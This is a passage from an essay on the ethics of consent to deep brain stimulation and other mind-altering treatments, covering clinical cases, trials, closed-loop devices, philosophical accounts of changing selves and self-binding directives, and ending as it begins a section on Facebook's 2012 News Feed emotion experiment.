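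Pugh thinks critics make too much of these lasting effects. The scarring seems to have done little harm to the many people treated for movement disorders, and patients have little reason to object to a benefit that outlasts the treatment. He also distinguishes temporary effects from effects that somebody can control. A cold, for example, is temporary, but nobody can choose when it ends. Many effects of DBS are both temporary and controllable, so a patient can try the treatment, find out what it does to her, and then decide whether to keep it.

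Reversibility is a good argument for preferring an electrode to a lesion when both work equally well. It is a weaker argument about consent, because the patient's wish to stop may fade under treatment. *Removing and reimplanting deep brain stimulation therapy devices in resistant OCD* presents a case in which surgeons removed the electrodes and later implanted new ones, and argues that this should help separate DBS from psychosurgery's bad reputation. The option of removal is useful for a patient whose treatment has failed, but not for one who is happy with a treatment she would be wiser to stop.

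Switching off the current also does not undo its effects on the patient's life. A man who spent his savings while manic will still be broke when the mania stops. Pugh sets aside permanent facts about the past because every medical procedure creates some, but for many patients these consequences would matter far more than a small scar in the brain.

### A choice made with the current off

A Dutch case shows how bad the options can be. A 62-year-old man had electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a brain structure that helps control movement, to treat advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after the operation, a hospital admitted him because the stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and had run up serious debts. A mood-stabilizing drug did not help.

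The psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described the case in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). Doctors could restore the man's normal mood and judgment by changing the settings, but his Parkinson's then left him bedridden. They found no setting in between, so he could live either in a nursing home, lucid but severely disabled, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move around and look after himself.

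His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent only in that state. He chose to have it on. The hospital then had him legally committed to the ward, as he wished.

The doctors were right to ask him with the current off, since he lacked capacity with it on. Pugh also has a point that the man was unusually well informed, because he had lived in both conditions. Gretchen Reb had nothing like this knowledge when she agreed to a lobotomy. But although the man's mind was clear, he was comparing the two conditions while in one of them and unable to get out of bed. Someone in that position might give up almost anything to move.

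His choice also took away his capacity to revoke it. Once the stimulation was on again, his doctors would have regarded him as incompetent to ask them either to stop or to continue. The sensible remedy is to let such consent expire. Doctors could agree with the patient, while he is competent, to switch off the current every few months and ask him again. He would be miserable for a day or two, but it would be worth it to check whether he still wanted to spend his life on a psychiatric ward.

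The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that the man may have felt more like himself under stimulation. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* objects that this is her interpretation and not something he is known to have told anyone. The objection is fair, and a simpler explanation is that he didn't want to be bedridden.

### Asking twice

A patient usually has capacity whether the stimulator is on or off, but she may still give different answers in the two states. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) illustrates this with an invented patient called Ruth, who has bowel cancer and a stimulator for Parkinson's that lowers her mood. Surgeons offer her a simple operation that would make her more comfortable, or a harder one that might remove the cancer. With the stimulator on, she fully understands both options but can't face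 the harder operation's long recovery. With it off, she feels able to manage the recovery and prefers the harder operation.

Ruth is fictional, but researchers have found changes in risk aversion among real Parkinson's patients with DBS. Meier and D'Sa therefore propose that clinicians offer to ask such patients about a treatment twice, once with the stimulator on and once with it off. If a patient seems to lack capacity, they propose that clinicians switch the device on or off at least once to see whether her capacity returns. This fits English law, which requires all practicable steps to help a person decide for herself. The current's effects wear off within a few hours, so the method is practical for DBS but not for a drug that stays in the body for weeks.

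If the two answers differ, Meier and D'Sa see five ways to proceed:

- Follow the answer she gives in her usual state, because she will probably live with the result in that state. This can go wrong if her settings later change.
- Follow her latest answer, as clinics often do now. She has had the most time to think, but she may have been in that state for only an hour.
- Follow her earliest answer. She has had the least time and information, and English law does not let an earlier decision bind a patient who still has capacity.
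- Write down her reasons in each state, show them to her in the other, and ask again.
- Change the treatments on offer until she picks the same one in both states. Often there is nothing to change, and she may end up with hardly any choice.

Meier and D'Sa do not choose between Ruth's conflicting preferences, since that would require a theory of which ones are really hers. For a decision as serious as hers, writing down her reasons seems best. She could then read in her own words that she had understood the same facts both times, and that only her dread of the recovery had changed. This would take a lot of clinicians' time, and she would still have no neutral position from which to decide, because the stimulator is always either on or off.

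Her judgment in her usual state is a reasonable basis for deciding a question about her bowels, but a much weaker one for deciding about the stimulator, because she would be judging the setting while under its influence.

### The patient who wanted to be a little happier

A 33-year-old man in Tübingen, Germany, had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens that had helped with his severe OCD and anxiety. When he came to the hospital for a replacement battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik looked for the best setting. Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins discussed the case in a 2012 article, and Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes it in detail.

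Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked the patient to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10. At 1 volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 2 volts they were 3 and 6. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10, his anxiety vanished, and he smiled broadly. "It's like being high on drugs," he said. At 5 volts the feeling was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. The two men agreed on 3 volts, which left him roughly normal on both scales and would not drain a $5,000 battery too fast.

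The next day, before going home, the patient asked Synofzik to turn the stimulation up after all. He felt fine, but he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks.

Synofzik refused. He explained that permanent rapture might not be healthy, and that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall so that good events could feel good. The patient gave in, agreed to return for checkups, and went home with the stimulator set to 3 volts. He soon stopped coming, and the clinic lost track of him.

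Synofzik and his colleagues argued that doctors have no duty to go beyond established therapeutic levels just because a patient wants it. They pointed out that patients don't decide how to calibrate a heart pacemaker either. But they saw nothing inherently wrong with using DBS to make people happier. They objected that nobody had shown it to be good for anyone, that it might do serious harm, and that it was very expensive.

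The pacemaker comparison is weak, as Frank also notices. A heart patient can't feel what her ideal rhythm is, whereas this patient's own ratings were the basis for choosing 3 volts. If his reports were good enough for that, they deserved some weight when he asked for a little more. He also made the request while at a setting that both men had accepted as normal. And neurologists are no better placed than anyone else to lecture a patient on the value of mood swings, since that is a view about how to live.

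Synofzik had better reasons to be careful. Only one volt separated bliss from severe anxiety. The electrodes were in a brain region involved in reward, and the man had tried 4 volts the day before, so the stimulation may have created his wish for more of it. Nobody could have determined whether it had by examining the wish. Even so, a brief trial at a slightly higher setting, with a fixed return date, might have supplied some of the missing evidence and kept him in touch with his doctors.

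A case report from 1986 gives the strongest grounds for refusing patients full control. An American woman with chronic pain had an electrode in her thalamus and a device that let her stimulate herself and adjust the current. She found that the stimulation was erotic and felt best at nearly full power. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected to wash, and spent whole days pressing the button. The stimulation disturbed her heart rhythm, and she developed an open sore on the finger she used. Her family eventually urged her to get help.

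Her device rewarded each press, and a constant setting offers no such reward, so we can infer less from her case about the man in Tübingen than it may seem. Patients can also be given some control without having as much as she did. In *Stimulation settings in subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation for parkinson's disease*, a study of one hospital's patients, clinicians usually let people adjust the strength at home with a handheld device, within limits the clinicians had set. Patients can then act on their own judgment without waiting for an appointment, and if the current distorts that judgment, the limits contain the damage.

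Specialists disagree about how often such distortion happens. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who pioneered DBS for depression, told Nautilus that stimulating the reward system produces people "who demand more and more current". The psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer, who treats depression by stimulating a reward pathway, replied that he had never seen even hypomania, a mild form of mania, in those patients, and that at worst they felt as if they had drunk too much coffee. But *Rewiring reward in addiction* lists several studies of nucleus accumbens stimulation in which clinicians changed the settings because a patient became hypomanic. Both findings can be right, since the targets differ.

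### Whether stimulation changes personality

Mania is easy for others to spot, but there is also debate about patients who appear well yet feel, or seem to their families, like somebody else. In 2006 the neurologist Michael Schüpbach and colleagues described Parkinson's patients whose movement had improved greatly after DBS but who struggled with their marriages, work and sense of who they were. *Losing Meaning* collects other patient complaints, including alienation, impulsiveness, loss of vitality and "feeling like a robot".

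The philosopher Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people with OCD for *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*. One felt much better but still spent about as many hours on compulsions as before. Another recalled that after a change of settings they still washed with boiling water but sang while doing it, and called this "crazy."

This resembles what happened to the lobotomy patients who still heard voices but stopped minding them. But the singing patient could still see that something was wrong and say so, and clinicians can change a setting. De Haan and colleagues ask whether treatment has succeeded when a patient feels better but keeps doing what made life unbearable. It could well have succeeded for the first patient, but surely not for someone who is still scalding their hands.

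In 2018 Frederic Gilbert and colleagues reviewed the literature and found many papers theorizing about changes in personality and identity but very few first-hand studies of patients. They argued that the theorists were relying on a handful of case reports and a good deal of speculation. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a more recent review of the psychology and ethics, also reports calls for firmer evidence and more cautious conclusions.

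Gilbert and colleagues are right that nobody knows how common these changes are. But single cases can still show that stimulation sometimes causes them, especially when the effect varies with the strength of the current. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who attacked medical staff and his family two days after surgery, and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His doctors found that his aggression varied with the strength of the stimulation. They eventually controlled the aggression with a moderate dose of an antipsychotic.

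Recovery could also explain many of the quieter changes. Pugh describes the "burden of normality", the trouble some people have when their lives are suddenly no longer organized around a long illness. Stimulation could change a marriage in this way just by treating the illness as intended. A husband who has spent fifteen years as a carer may not know what his role is once his wife can drive herself to the shops, and she may not want to go back to being looked after.

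A patient deciding on surgery should hear about both possibilities, because either could disrupt her life. The distinction matters more after surgery, when a clinician can try another setting if the current is making her irritable. But if she is irritable because everyone still treats her as an invalid, turning down the current will bring back her tremor without addressing the cause.

### What volunteers agree to

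Leentjens, Schruers and colleagues (2021), in *Ethische aandachtspunten bij de verdere ontwikkeling van psychiatrische diepe hersenstimulatie*, describe DBS as experimental for every psychiatric condition except OCD and say that the small number of patients makes it hard to gather good data. Experts at a two-day conference had drawn up guidance, published in 2009, on protecting volunteers in psychiatric DBS trials.

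That same year the US Food and Drug Administration allowed DBS for severe OCD under a humanitarian device exemption. The exemption is for conditions that affect few people, and it does not require the maker to prove that the device works. Joseph Fins, one of Synofzik's co-authors, and other colleagues argued that this was a misuse of the exemption, because the treatment entered use without the trials that could have tested it properly. This matters for consent because a patient who hears that the government has authorized a device will naturally assume that somebody has shown it to be effective.

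Companies did run sham-controlled trials for depression. Every patient in such a trial has brain surgery, but some patients' stimulators stay off for the first months, and neither the patients nor the people assessing them know whose are off. In RECLAIM, one of two large American trials, active stimulation did no better than sham. In the other, BROADEN, sponsored by the device maker St. Jude, symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups after six months. St. Jude stopped enrolling patients early and ended the study in 2015, according to Healthcare Brew (2024).

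The neurosurgeon Brian Kopell told Healthcare Brew that BROADEN was not a "failed trial" and had not proved that the treatment doesn't work. Kopell has an interest in the matter as lead neurosurgeon for BROADEN's successor, but he is right that poor results don't prove a treatment ineffective. Six months may also be too short to judge this one, because Mayberg found that lasting improvement came gradually. Researchers at Emory University later reported that patients improved with stimulation of the same region. Still, anyone considering the operation should be told that the sham-controlled results were poor. Some hospitals already offer the operation for depression, with a disclaimer that regulators have not approved it for this purpose.

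The successor trial, TRANSCEND, aims to enroll 100 people aged 22 to 70 whom at least four different antidepressant treatments have failed to help, according to *Abbott Launches Clinical Study for New Depression Treatment*. Mount Sinai (2025) announced the first implant that March. The trial was still recruiting in June 2026, according to CenterWatch's *Treatment ResistAnt Depression Subcallosal CingulatE Network DBS (TRANSCEND)*. Abbott, the sponsor, still describes the device as investigational on its page *Deep Brain Stimulation Therapy*.

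Ethicists worry that volunteers confuse a trial with treatment, and expect doctors to choose whatever is best for them even though the protocol determines their care. *Nothing to Lose, Absolutely Everything to Gain* asked patients in a depression trial and their caregivers what they expected. Their answers were largely realistic. Most knew that responses vary and that finding a good setting takes time, and they distinguished what they hoped for from what they expected. Some worried about getting an inactive setting but understood why the research needed it. A few expected to benefit almost at once, like the people in "miracle" stories they had heard.

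Patients can also still have wrong expectations after the operation. One of Mayberg's patients, who had once had a drinking problem, went home and waited for her electrodes to make her feel intoxicated. Mayberg had to explain that they would not. The treatment had reduced her symptoms, and what she did with her life after that was up to her.

The study's title, which quotes a participant, points to a different weakness in consent. Someone who believes she has nothing to lose will not weigh the risks carefully, and illness may also have affected her ability to weigh them. Mandarelli, Moretti and colleagues (2018), in *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation*, note that most of the disorders treated with DBS can affect memory, attention and planning. Parkinson's patients have options that are less experimental, yet in *How Women and Men with Parkinson's Disease Approach Decision‐Making*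 some felt they had so few alternatives that having DBS seemed less like a decision. Desperation is a good reason for independent review, but it does not make a person incompetent, and it would be cruel to turn her away because of it.

### After the trial

A trial can fail on average even though one patient is better than she has been in twenty years. She still needs someone to adjust her settings and replace her battery. According to Nautilus, batteries last three to five years, the system costs $20,000, and the operation and hospital care cost another $50,000 to $100,000. She may well be unable to pay for any of this, and the sponsor no longer has a scientific reason to pay. If the maker goes out of business, compatible parts may be unavailable.

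Her treatment would then be reversible in a way she did not have in mind when she signed the form. Pugh values DBS because the patient can control when its effects start and stop. A dead battery takes away that control, as a lesion would, and may bring back the depression.

Researchers and sponsors have a duty to plan for this because they created the dependence. Before surgery, the volunteer should know who will pay for batteries and clinic visits if the treatment helps her, who will pay to remove the electrodes if it doesn't, and what will happen if the company fails. A promise from the company would be of little use if it failed, so the money would have to come from a fund or an insurer that could still pay. A volunteer can still consent if nobody has made any arrangements, but she should know that before the operation.

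### When an algorithm adjusts the current

In ordinary DBS, the current stays the same until somebody changes it. In closed-loop (or adaptive) stimulation, the implant also records brain activity, and an algorithm raises or lowers the current in response.

Parkinson's suits this approach because it has a usable signal. Many patients have unusually strong beta oscillations, a rhythm of electrical activity, in the subthalamic nucleus. *Clinical utility of evoked potentials for programming subthalamic deep brain stimulation* reports that DBS weakens this rhythm, and that patients move better the more it weakens. An adaptive system can therefore increase the current when the rhythm strengthens and reduce it when the rhythm weakens. American regulators approved such a system for Parkinson's in February 2025. Psychiatry has no equally well-established signal, although González and colleagues expect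 it to use adaptive stimulation in the future.

The system may make too many adjustments in a day for anyone to approve each one. The patient instead consents to a rule that sets which signal the algorithm follows, what it tries to achieve, and how far it may change the stimulation. This seems acceptable for a tremor, because the aim is hardly controversial and the patient will see her hand shake if the rule works badly.

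Consent is harder to judge when the implant treats mood. Suppose a woman with depression has an implant that adds current whenever it detects a pattern of brain activity associated with her worst days. When her brother dies, the pattern appears, the current rises, and she gets through the funeral feeling oddly all right. She agreed to a treatment for depression, and the algorithm followed its rule correctly, but she may never have considered whether she wanted it to apply to grief. She may not even find out that it did. Meier and D'Sa point out that patients often can't separate the effects of stimulation from their own thinking, because the two merge into a single coherent story.

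Closed-loop stimulation also makes it harder to check her answers. With a constant current, a clinician can ask her a question with the stimulator on and again with it off. If the current changes with her state of mind, "on" is no longer a single condition, and the advice to trust her usual state loses much of its meaning. Clinicians could instead hold the current at a few fixed levels during a visit and ask her the question at each one, but that would take most of a day.

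Synofzik told the man in Tübingen why he would not go above 3 volts, and the man could disagree or look for another doctor. In a closed-loop system, the person who programs the target and the limits makes that decision in advance, perhaps without realizing that it is a decision about how happy the patient should be. The patient should therefore help set both. She should be able to see a record of what the system has done, discuss it at regular visits, and switch to a constant current whenever she likes. If the maker later changes the signal or widens the limits, even through a software update, that is a new treatment and needs her consent again.

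## Whether the earlier or the later self can authorize the change

Meier and D'Sa left open the question of which preferences are really a person's own. Philosophers have offered several theories about this since the 1970s, mostly with addicts or new parents in mind rather than surgical patients. A treatment that changes what a person wants is a hard test for all these theories, especially if it also changes what she wants to want.

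### Approving of one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account of free will rests on higher-order preferences, which he called second-order desires. The smoker who wants not to want cigarettes has one. As Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a person's will is the desire that actually moves her to act, and a second-order volition is a wish that a particular desire be her will. Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who craves a drug but also wants not to take it. He wants the second desire to move him to act, but the craving does instead, so his will is not free.

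This explains why it is good to cure an addict who hates his craving. But a doctor could resolve the conflict between his two levels of desire either by removing the craving or by making him content with it. If a pill made him content, he would keep taking the drug, and he would have the will he wants to have.

Frankfurt gave part of an answer in a passage quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College. He wrote that a person exercises free will by securing the match between the two levels, and that someone may feel a lack of freedom if he knows that the match is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". By that standard the pill did not free the addict, because the doctor brought about the match. But the addict might know this and still feel no lack of freedom, since the pill could also have changed how he feels about the doctor's role.

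The same thing happens without pills in an example from Pettigrew's (2021) *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. A man prefers friends and volunteering to raising a child, and is glad to have those priorities. If he adopts, he will probably come to prefer life with the child and be glad of that instead. His higher-order preferences would change along with his first-order ones, so consulting them requires first deciding whether to use the earlier or the later set.

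In the early 1980s, Jon Elster used Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes to illustrate adaptive preferences, which are wants that have adjusted to what is available. The fox can't reach the grapes, so he decides they are sour. If a farmer then fenced them off, the fox would lose nothing he wanted, and someone who judged policies only by whether they satisfied people's wants would see no harm in the fence. Elster argued that the fox thinks the grapes are sour because he expects to go without them. His indifference therefore can't justify keeping them from him.

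Elster's argument also works against a surgeon who defends an operation by saying that the patient no longer minds. The patient's approval of her new outlook, however thorough, does not justify the operation, because the operation produced it. This improves on Frankfurt's account. But Elster was writing about people who adjust to narrow options, and a lobotomy can change a patient's wants without changing her options. Some adjustments are also sensible, and Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many are fully rational. A boy who stops growing at five foot four and loses interest in becoming a goalkeeper does not need his ambition restored. Elster's argument shows that approval produced by a change cannot justify it, but does not show which changes are acceptable.

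John Christman made the history of a desire part of the test for autonomy. Mele quotes his conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she paid attention to how it developed and did not resist, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not come from something that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational.

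These conditions rule out many lobotomies, since an operation that reduces insight also inhibits self-reflection. They are less effective at ruling out a treatment that leaves the intellect intact. Suppose a drug leaves a legal aid lawyer as sharp as ever but gradually makes her care more about money than about her clients, and makes her pleased to be that sort of person. When someone explains what the drug did, she thinks it over carefully and sees nothing to resist, though she would have been appalled before her first dose. If the drug takes six weeks to work, she might fail Christman's test in week two but pass it in week five.

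Pettigrew asks when a person must endorse her preferences for them to count as autonomous. If she only has to endorse them while she has them, an addict's desire for the drug counts as autonomous as long as he is pleased with his addiction. Requiring her to have endorsed them beforehand would rule out the new preferences of many people whom parenthood has changed.

### What a person cannot know beforehand

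L. A. Paul argues that, for some changes, the earlier self can't decide by thinking hard about what her later life would be like. *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul 2019) defines a transformative experience as one that teaches a person something she could learn only by having it, and also changes what she cares about. Paul's examples include having a first child, joining the military and becoming a vampire.

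In Paul's vampire example, all your friends who have become vampires love it and urge you to join them. They admit that drinking blood sounded disgusting beforehand, but say you have to become a vampire to understand its value. They may be right, but Paul points out that the bite may have twisted their desires, in which case they would recommend it whether or not it was good for them. The same doubt applies to the grateful letters to Freeman.

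Paul's claim is a problem for informed consent only when a decision depends on what the new life would be like to live. A man who asks for hormone implants because he is afraid he will assault someone needs to know whether the implants will stop him, not how it feels to have little sexual desire. Consent is much stronger when a patient wants a result she can already understand and value than when her doctors promise that she will feel like a new woman.

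Paul thinks people can still choose rationally if they value discovering what an experience is like, whether or not the experience is good. Bykvist (2015), in a review of *Transformative Experience*, calls this answer surprising. Paul's answer might suit someone deciding whether to emigrate, but few people have brain surgery to discover what the experience is like.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) considers another reply, which is to treat ignorance of one's future values as ordinary uncertainty. A patient could ask how earlier patients fared and estimate the odds that she would welcome the result. Paul rightly objects that odds of joy and stress can't convey what the life would be like, but people accept the same limitation when they choose a career. The more serious problem is that even with perfect information, a patient would not know whether to judge by her earlier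 or her later values. The Dutch Parkinson's patient had lived both with and without stimulation, and he still had to decide while in one of those states.

### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew's own solution is to count all of a person's selves. The present self decides on behalf of the past and future selves as well, rather like an official acting for citizens who disagree. Each self puts a value on each possible life, and the present self takes a weighted average of these values.

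Here is how this might work for an anxious woman considering a lobotomy. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity she has only two selves.

| Who is judging | Life with the operation | Life without it |
|---|---|---|
| Her earlier self | 10 | 40 |
| Her later self, if she has the operation | 80 | 20 |

If she refuses, her values stay as they are, so life without the operation scores 40 whatever the weights. The score for the operation depends on how much her earlier self counts:

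- With three quarters of the weight on the earlier self, it scores (0.75 × 10) + (0.25 × 80) = 27.5, so she should refuse.
- With equal weights, it scores (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 80) = 45, so she should accept.
- With all the weight on the later self, it scores 80, twice as much as refusing.

The verdict changes when the earlier self's share falls below four sevenths, or about 57 percent. Someone who counts only the later self ignores both what the patient cared about beforehand and her refusal. They will approve this operation and any other that leaves the patient content enough.

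Pettigrew holds that every self should normally get some weight, because they are all parts of one person, though a self with morally abhorrent values may get none. A self whom the decision affects especially heavily may have a claim to more weight, and a person may give less to a future self in whom she does not recognize herself. These considerations conflict in the case of a lobotomy. The later self may have to live with the result for forty years, which favors giving her more weight, but she may also be a stranger to the earlier self, which favors giving her less. Within these limits, Pettigrew leaves the choice of weights to the person deciding.

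*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) asks when a government may nudge people, meaning steer their choices by how it presents the options, into lives that will change their values. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging, proposed judging a nudge by whether the people nudged would consider themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew thinks this test is too easy to pass. In his 2021 paper, he imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a reluctant man into adopting a child. The man comes to love the child, learns what the government did, and is glad of it.

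Pettigrew shows that asking people both before and after a change can also fail. Suppose a man values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, he will become disenchanted with life in general and value the two at 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, so he would approve of a nudge toward adoption both times. But if his earlier self gets three quarters of the weight, adopting scores 99, while staying childless, which leaves his values unchanged, scores 120. Pettigrew therefore requires the weighted scores to favor the change whether the person calculates them before or after it.

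This second example fits some lobotomies better than it fits most parents. A desperate patient might want the operation beforehand and still mildly prefer it afterwards, while caring much less about anything. The operation would then be bad for her even though she approved of it both before and after.

A woman who says she is happy after her operation might value her life at 80 or at 12, so it is hard to know which example a real patient resembles. Pettigrew devotes a chapter of his book to whether anyone can compare values between selves at all. Weighting also rewards treatments for producing approval. If a surgeon could make the woman in the table value her life after the operation at 200, the operation would score 57.5 even with three quarters of the weight on her earlier self, and her objection would be outweighed. She could protect herself by giving that future self almost no weight,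 but a person who has never thought about this won't have done so.

A weighted score measures only whether a change is good for someone, and a good outcome doesn't replace permission. Only the earlier self exists before a lobotomy, so only she can permit it. The later self's approval may be a reason to forgive the surgeon. With a drug or a brain stimulator, the later self has more power because she can tell the doctor to stop.

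Pettigrew also thinks a good result is not enough to justify changing what people want. Some people have not settled how much their future selves should count. He does not think a government may steer them toward a life they would have rejected if they had settled it, even if they would sincerely endorse their new ends afterwards. He objects that nobody with so much power over people's lives should be shaping what they live for.

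### Binding the later self

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Psychiatry has a version of this called a Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, describes it as advance consent to involuntary treatment in a crisis. The patient can't revoke it during the kind of crisis she wrote it for.

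Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) describes a patient known as J.S., who had no such contract. While an antipsychotic drug was keeping him well, he signed consent forms to try an experimental one. He first had to stop his existing medication, and he became psychotic again and refused the new drug. The research unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent did not override this refusal, and the unit withdrew him. Back on his old medication, J.S. learned what had happened and begged for another chance.

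*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man asking as a later self and not as him.

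The best objection to such contracts comes from this speech. If the middle-aged landowner is still the same man, he has as much right as anyone else to change his mind. If he has changed so much that he is effectively a different man, the young idealist was signing away someone else's freedom. Pettigrew describes a related conflict. An app that locks a person out of social media after five minutes serves the earlier self who installed it, but it takes an option away from the later self who wants to stay logged in.

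*Binding the Self* (2023) argues that a person's earlier instructions can bind her later self only if they express the values she still holds better than her later words do. A woman in a manic episode may insist on remortgaging her house while still caring about her children's security. Her earlier instruction to stop her expresses that concern better than her present demand does, so it binds her. But if the nobleman has sincerely abandoned socialism by the age of fifty, the document no longer expresses anything he values, and his wife may tear it up.

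This seems the right rule for illness, but it gives little protection against a treatment that replaces a person's values. Suppose a patient instructs her doctors to turn off her stimulator if she ever loses interest in her work, and she then loses interest and wants the stimulator left on. If her interest returns a few hours after the current stops, we can reasonably say she valued her work all along and the current was suppressing this. Her doctors should therefore follow the instruction at least long enough to see whether her interest returns. After a lobotomy, a patient may no longer have the values her earlier instruction expressed.

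Whether the instruction is a permission or a refusal also matters. Enforcing J.S.'s permission would have meant medicating him while he protested. His later pleas suggest that he had wanted to get well all along, so his consent may well have had authority by the standard of *Binding the Self*. The lawyer was still right, because J.S. was in a study, and research subjects need to be free to leave. An advance refusal is much easier to honor. If a patient tells her clinic never to raise her stimulator above 3 volts, however much she later begs, the clinic can obey by doing nothing. This may deprive her of something she badly wants, but nobody has to restrain her. A refusal should therefore bind in more cases than a permission, which should bind only when the patient has lost capacity and the treatment is likely to restore it.

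That condition creates a practical problem because mania is easiest to treat early, when a patient is sleeping four hours a night and has started two businesses but can still explain coherently why she doesn't need a doctor. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies the main concern as how to be sure that a patient has lost capacity when doctors intervene so early. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that supporters usually mean the contracts to apply when the patient is most likely still legally competent. If doctors wait until she is clearly incompetent, she may already have spent her money. The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that few people complete one and that doctors rarely use them to justify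 compulsory care.

### Whether the means matter

Neil Levy thinks people are too suspicious of treatments that act directly on the brain. In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, he defends the view that a person's mind can extend beyond the skull, as when a man with a failing memory relies on a notebook to do what his memory used to do. If so, altering the brain can't be especially wrong merely because it happens inside the head.

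Levy also has a more modest version of the parity principle for people who don't believe that a notebook can be part of a mind. Under this version, they should worry equally about changes to the brain and changes to the environment wherever the same reasons for worry apply. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) rejects the bolder version and substantially revises this one. In an Oxford seminar, Levy argued that how a change to the mind affects the person matters morally, and that the means of making the change do not.

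The best case for this view comes from comparing good brain interventions with bad environmental ones. An antidepressant acts on brain chemistry, and it may enable a man to weigh reasons again after months when nothing seemed worth doing. A casino with no clocks or windows affects a gambler's brain only through his eyes and ears, but it makes him less likely to notice that it is 4 a.m. A rule should therefore treat the casino as more suspect than the drug, even though the drug works from inside.

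The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argue that the law protects bodies and brains systematically but minds only in some cases, and they propose making severe interference with another person's mind a crime. Douglas and Forsberg (2021) credit their article *Crimes Against Minds* with proposing a legal right to mental self-determination. Bublitz and Merkel distinguish indirect influences, which a person's mind has to process, from direct ones, which bypass that processing. They argue that direct influences leave people with mental states that they control less and that reflect less of who they are.

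Appetite shows why this is plausible. A photograph of a burger can make a driver hungry, but she can recognize an advertisement, remember that she has just eaten, and drive on. If a restaurant secretly put an appetite-stimulating hormone in its bread, she would want more food. She could still resist the hunger, but she would have no reason to suspect its cause. Bublitz and Merkel accept that informed consent can justify direct interventions, within limits.

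Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, think the distinction between direct and indirect means matters only because it roughly matches the distinction between active interventions, which need the person's own effort to work, and passive ones, which don't. They compare therapy for anger with deep brain stimulation. A man in therapy may notice after a few weeks that he is becoming less violent but also less spontaneous, which he dislikes. He can keep some of the changes, reject others, or stop doing the exercises. The therapy works only while he cooperates, so in effect he renews his consent every week, whereas a stimulator doesn't need his cooperation once it is running.

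Focquaert and Schermer worry most about changes the person does not notice. After brain stimulation, a man may become more irritable or impatient and sincerely deny it, even though his wife and colleagues see it clearly. He can't approve or reject a change he doesn't know about. They want doctors to warn patients beforehand that others may notice changes first, and to help patients review those changes afterwards. With such safeguards, they consider passive interventions such as brain stimulation acceptable.

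Gaus, in *Active participation in one's own moral enhancement*, objects that this kind of participation is "either rare or worthless". Pettigrew mentions evidence that gives him some support: people who join the police tend to take on the values of the job and become more conformist. A recruit works hard every day and could resign at any time, but she may never notice the change or decide to accept it. Her effort goes into the job, so it is not consent to becoming a different sort of person. *Reply to Elisabeth Shaw* (Schermer and Focquaert, 2015) largely accepts a critic's more detailed analysis, which considers features such as how suddenly an intervention takes effect. This is more useful than sorting everything into active and passive, because the speed of an influence can affect whether a person notices it.

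Thomas Douglas has since argued for a right against mental interference, which the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) summarizes. The right covers actions that significantly alter someone's mental states through a process that doesn't respond to the reasons for and against the change. If a friend persuades a man to leave his job by arguing that it is ruining his health, her influence should weaken if a medical exam finds him healthy. A drug in his coffee that made him hate the job would work just as well whether or not he had good reason to leave, and so might a slogan he heard fifty times a day.

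Levy is right that whether an influence acts inside or outside the skull makes no moral difference in itself, and Bublitz and Merkel are right that it matters whether the influence passes through a person's reasoning. Consent can supply that reasoning when the method bypasses it. A smoker who chooses a nicotine patch has reasons for choosing it, even though the patch does not work through her reasoning.

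Skeptics think such a right either adds nothing or forbids too much. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel, to whom Aas responds in *In defence of mental integrity*, argue that more familiar rights already explain what is wrong in these cases, and that people are not generally obliged to avoid influencing each other's minds. The second objection is serious, because ordinary life would be impossible if every such influence needed consent. Douglas can reply that his right covers only significant alterations, but that leaves open how to count an influence that is trivial each time and goes on for years.

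## Platforms that altered moods and tastes without asking, 2012 to 2025

Social media feeds influence people a little at a time, over years. Most people's friends post more on Facebook than anyone could read, so an algorithm chooses which posts appear in each user's News Feed. For one week in January 2012, Facebook tested whether it could change users' emotions through the News Feed.

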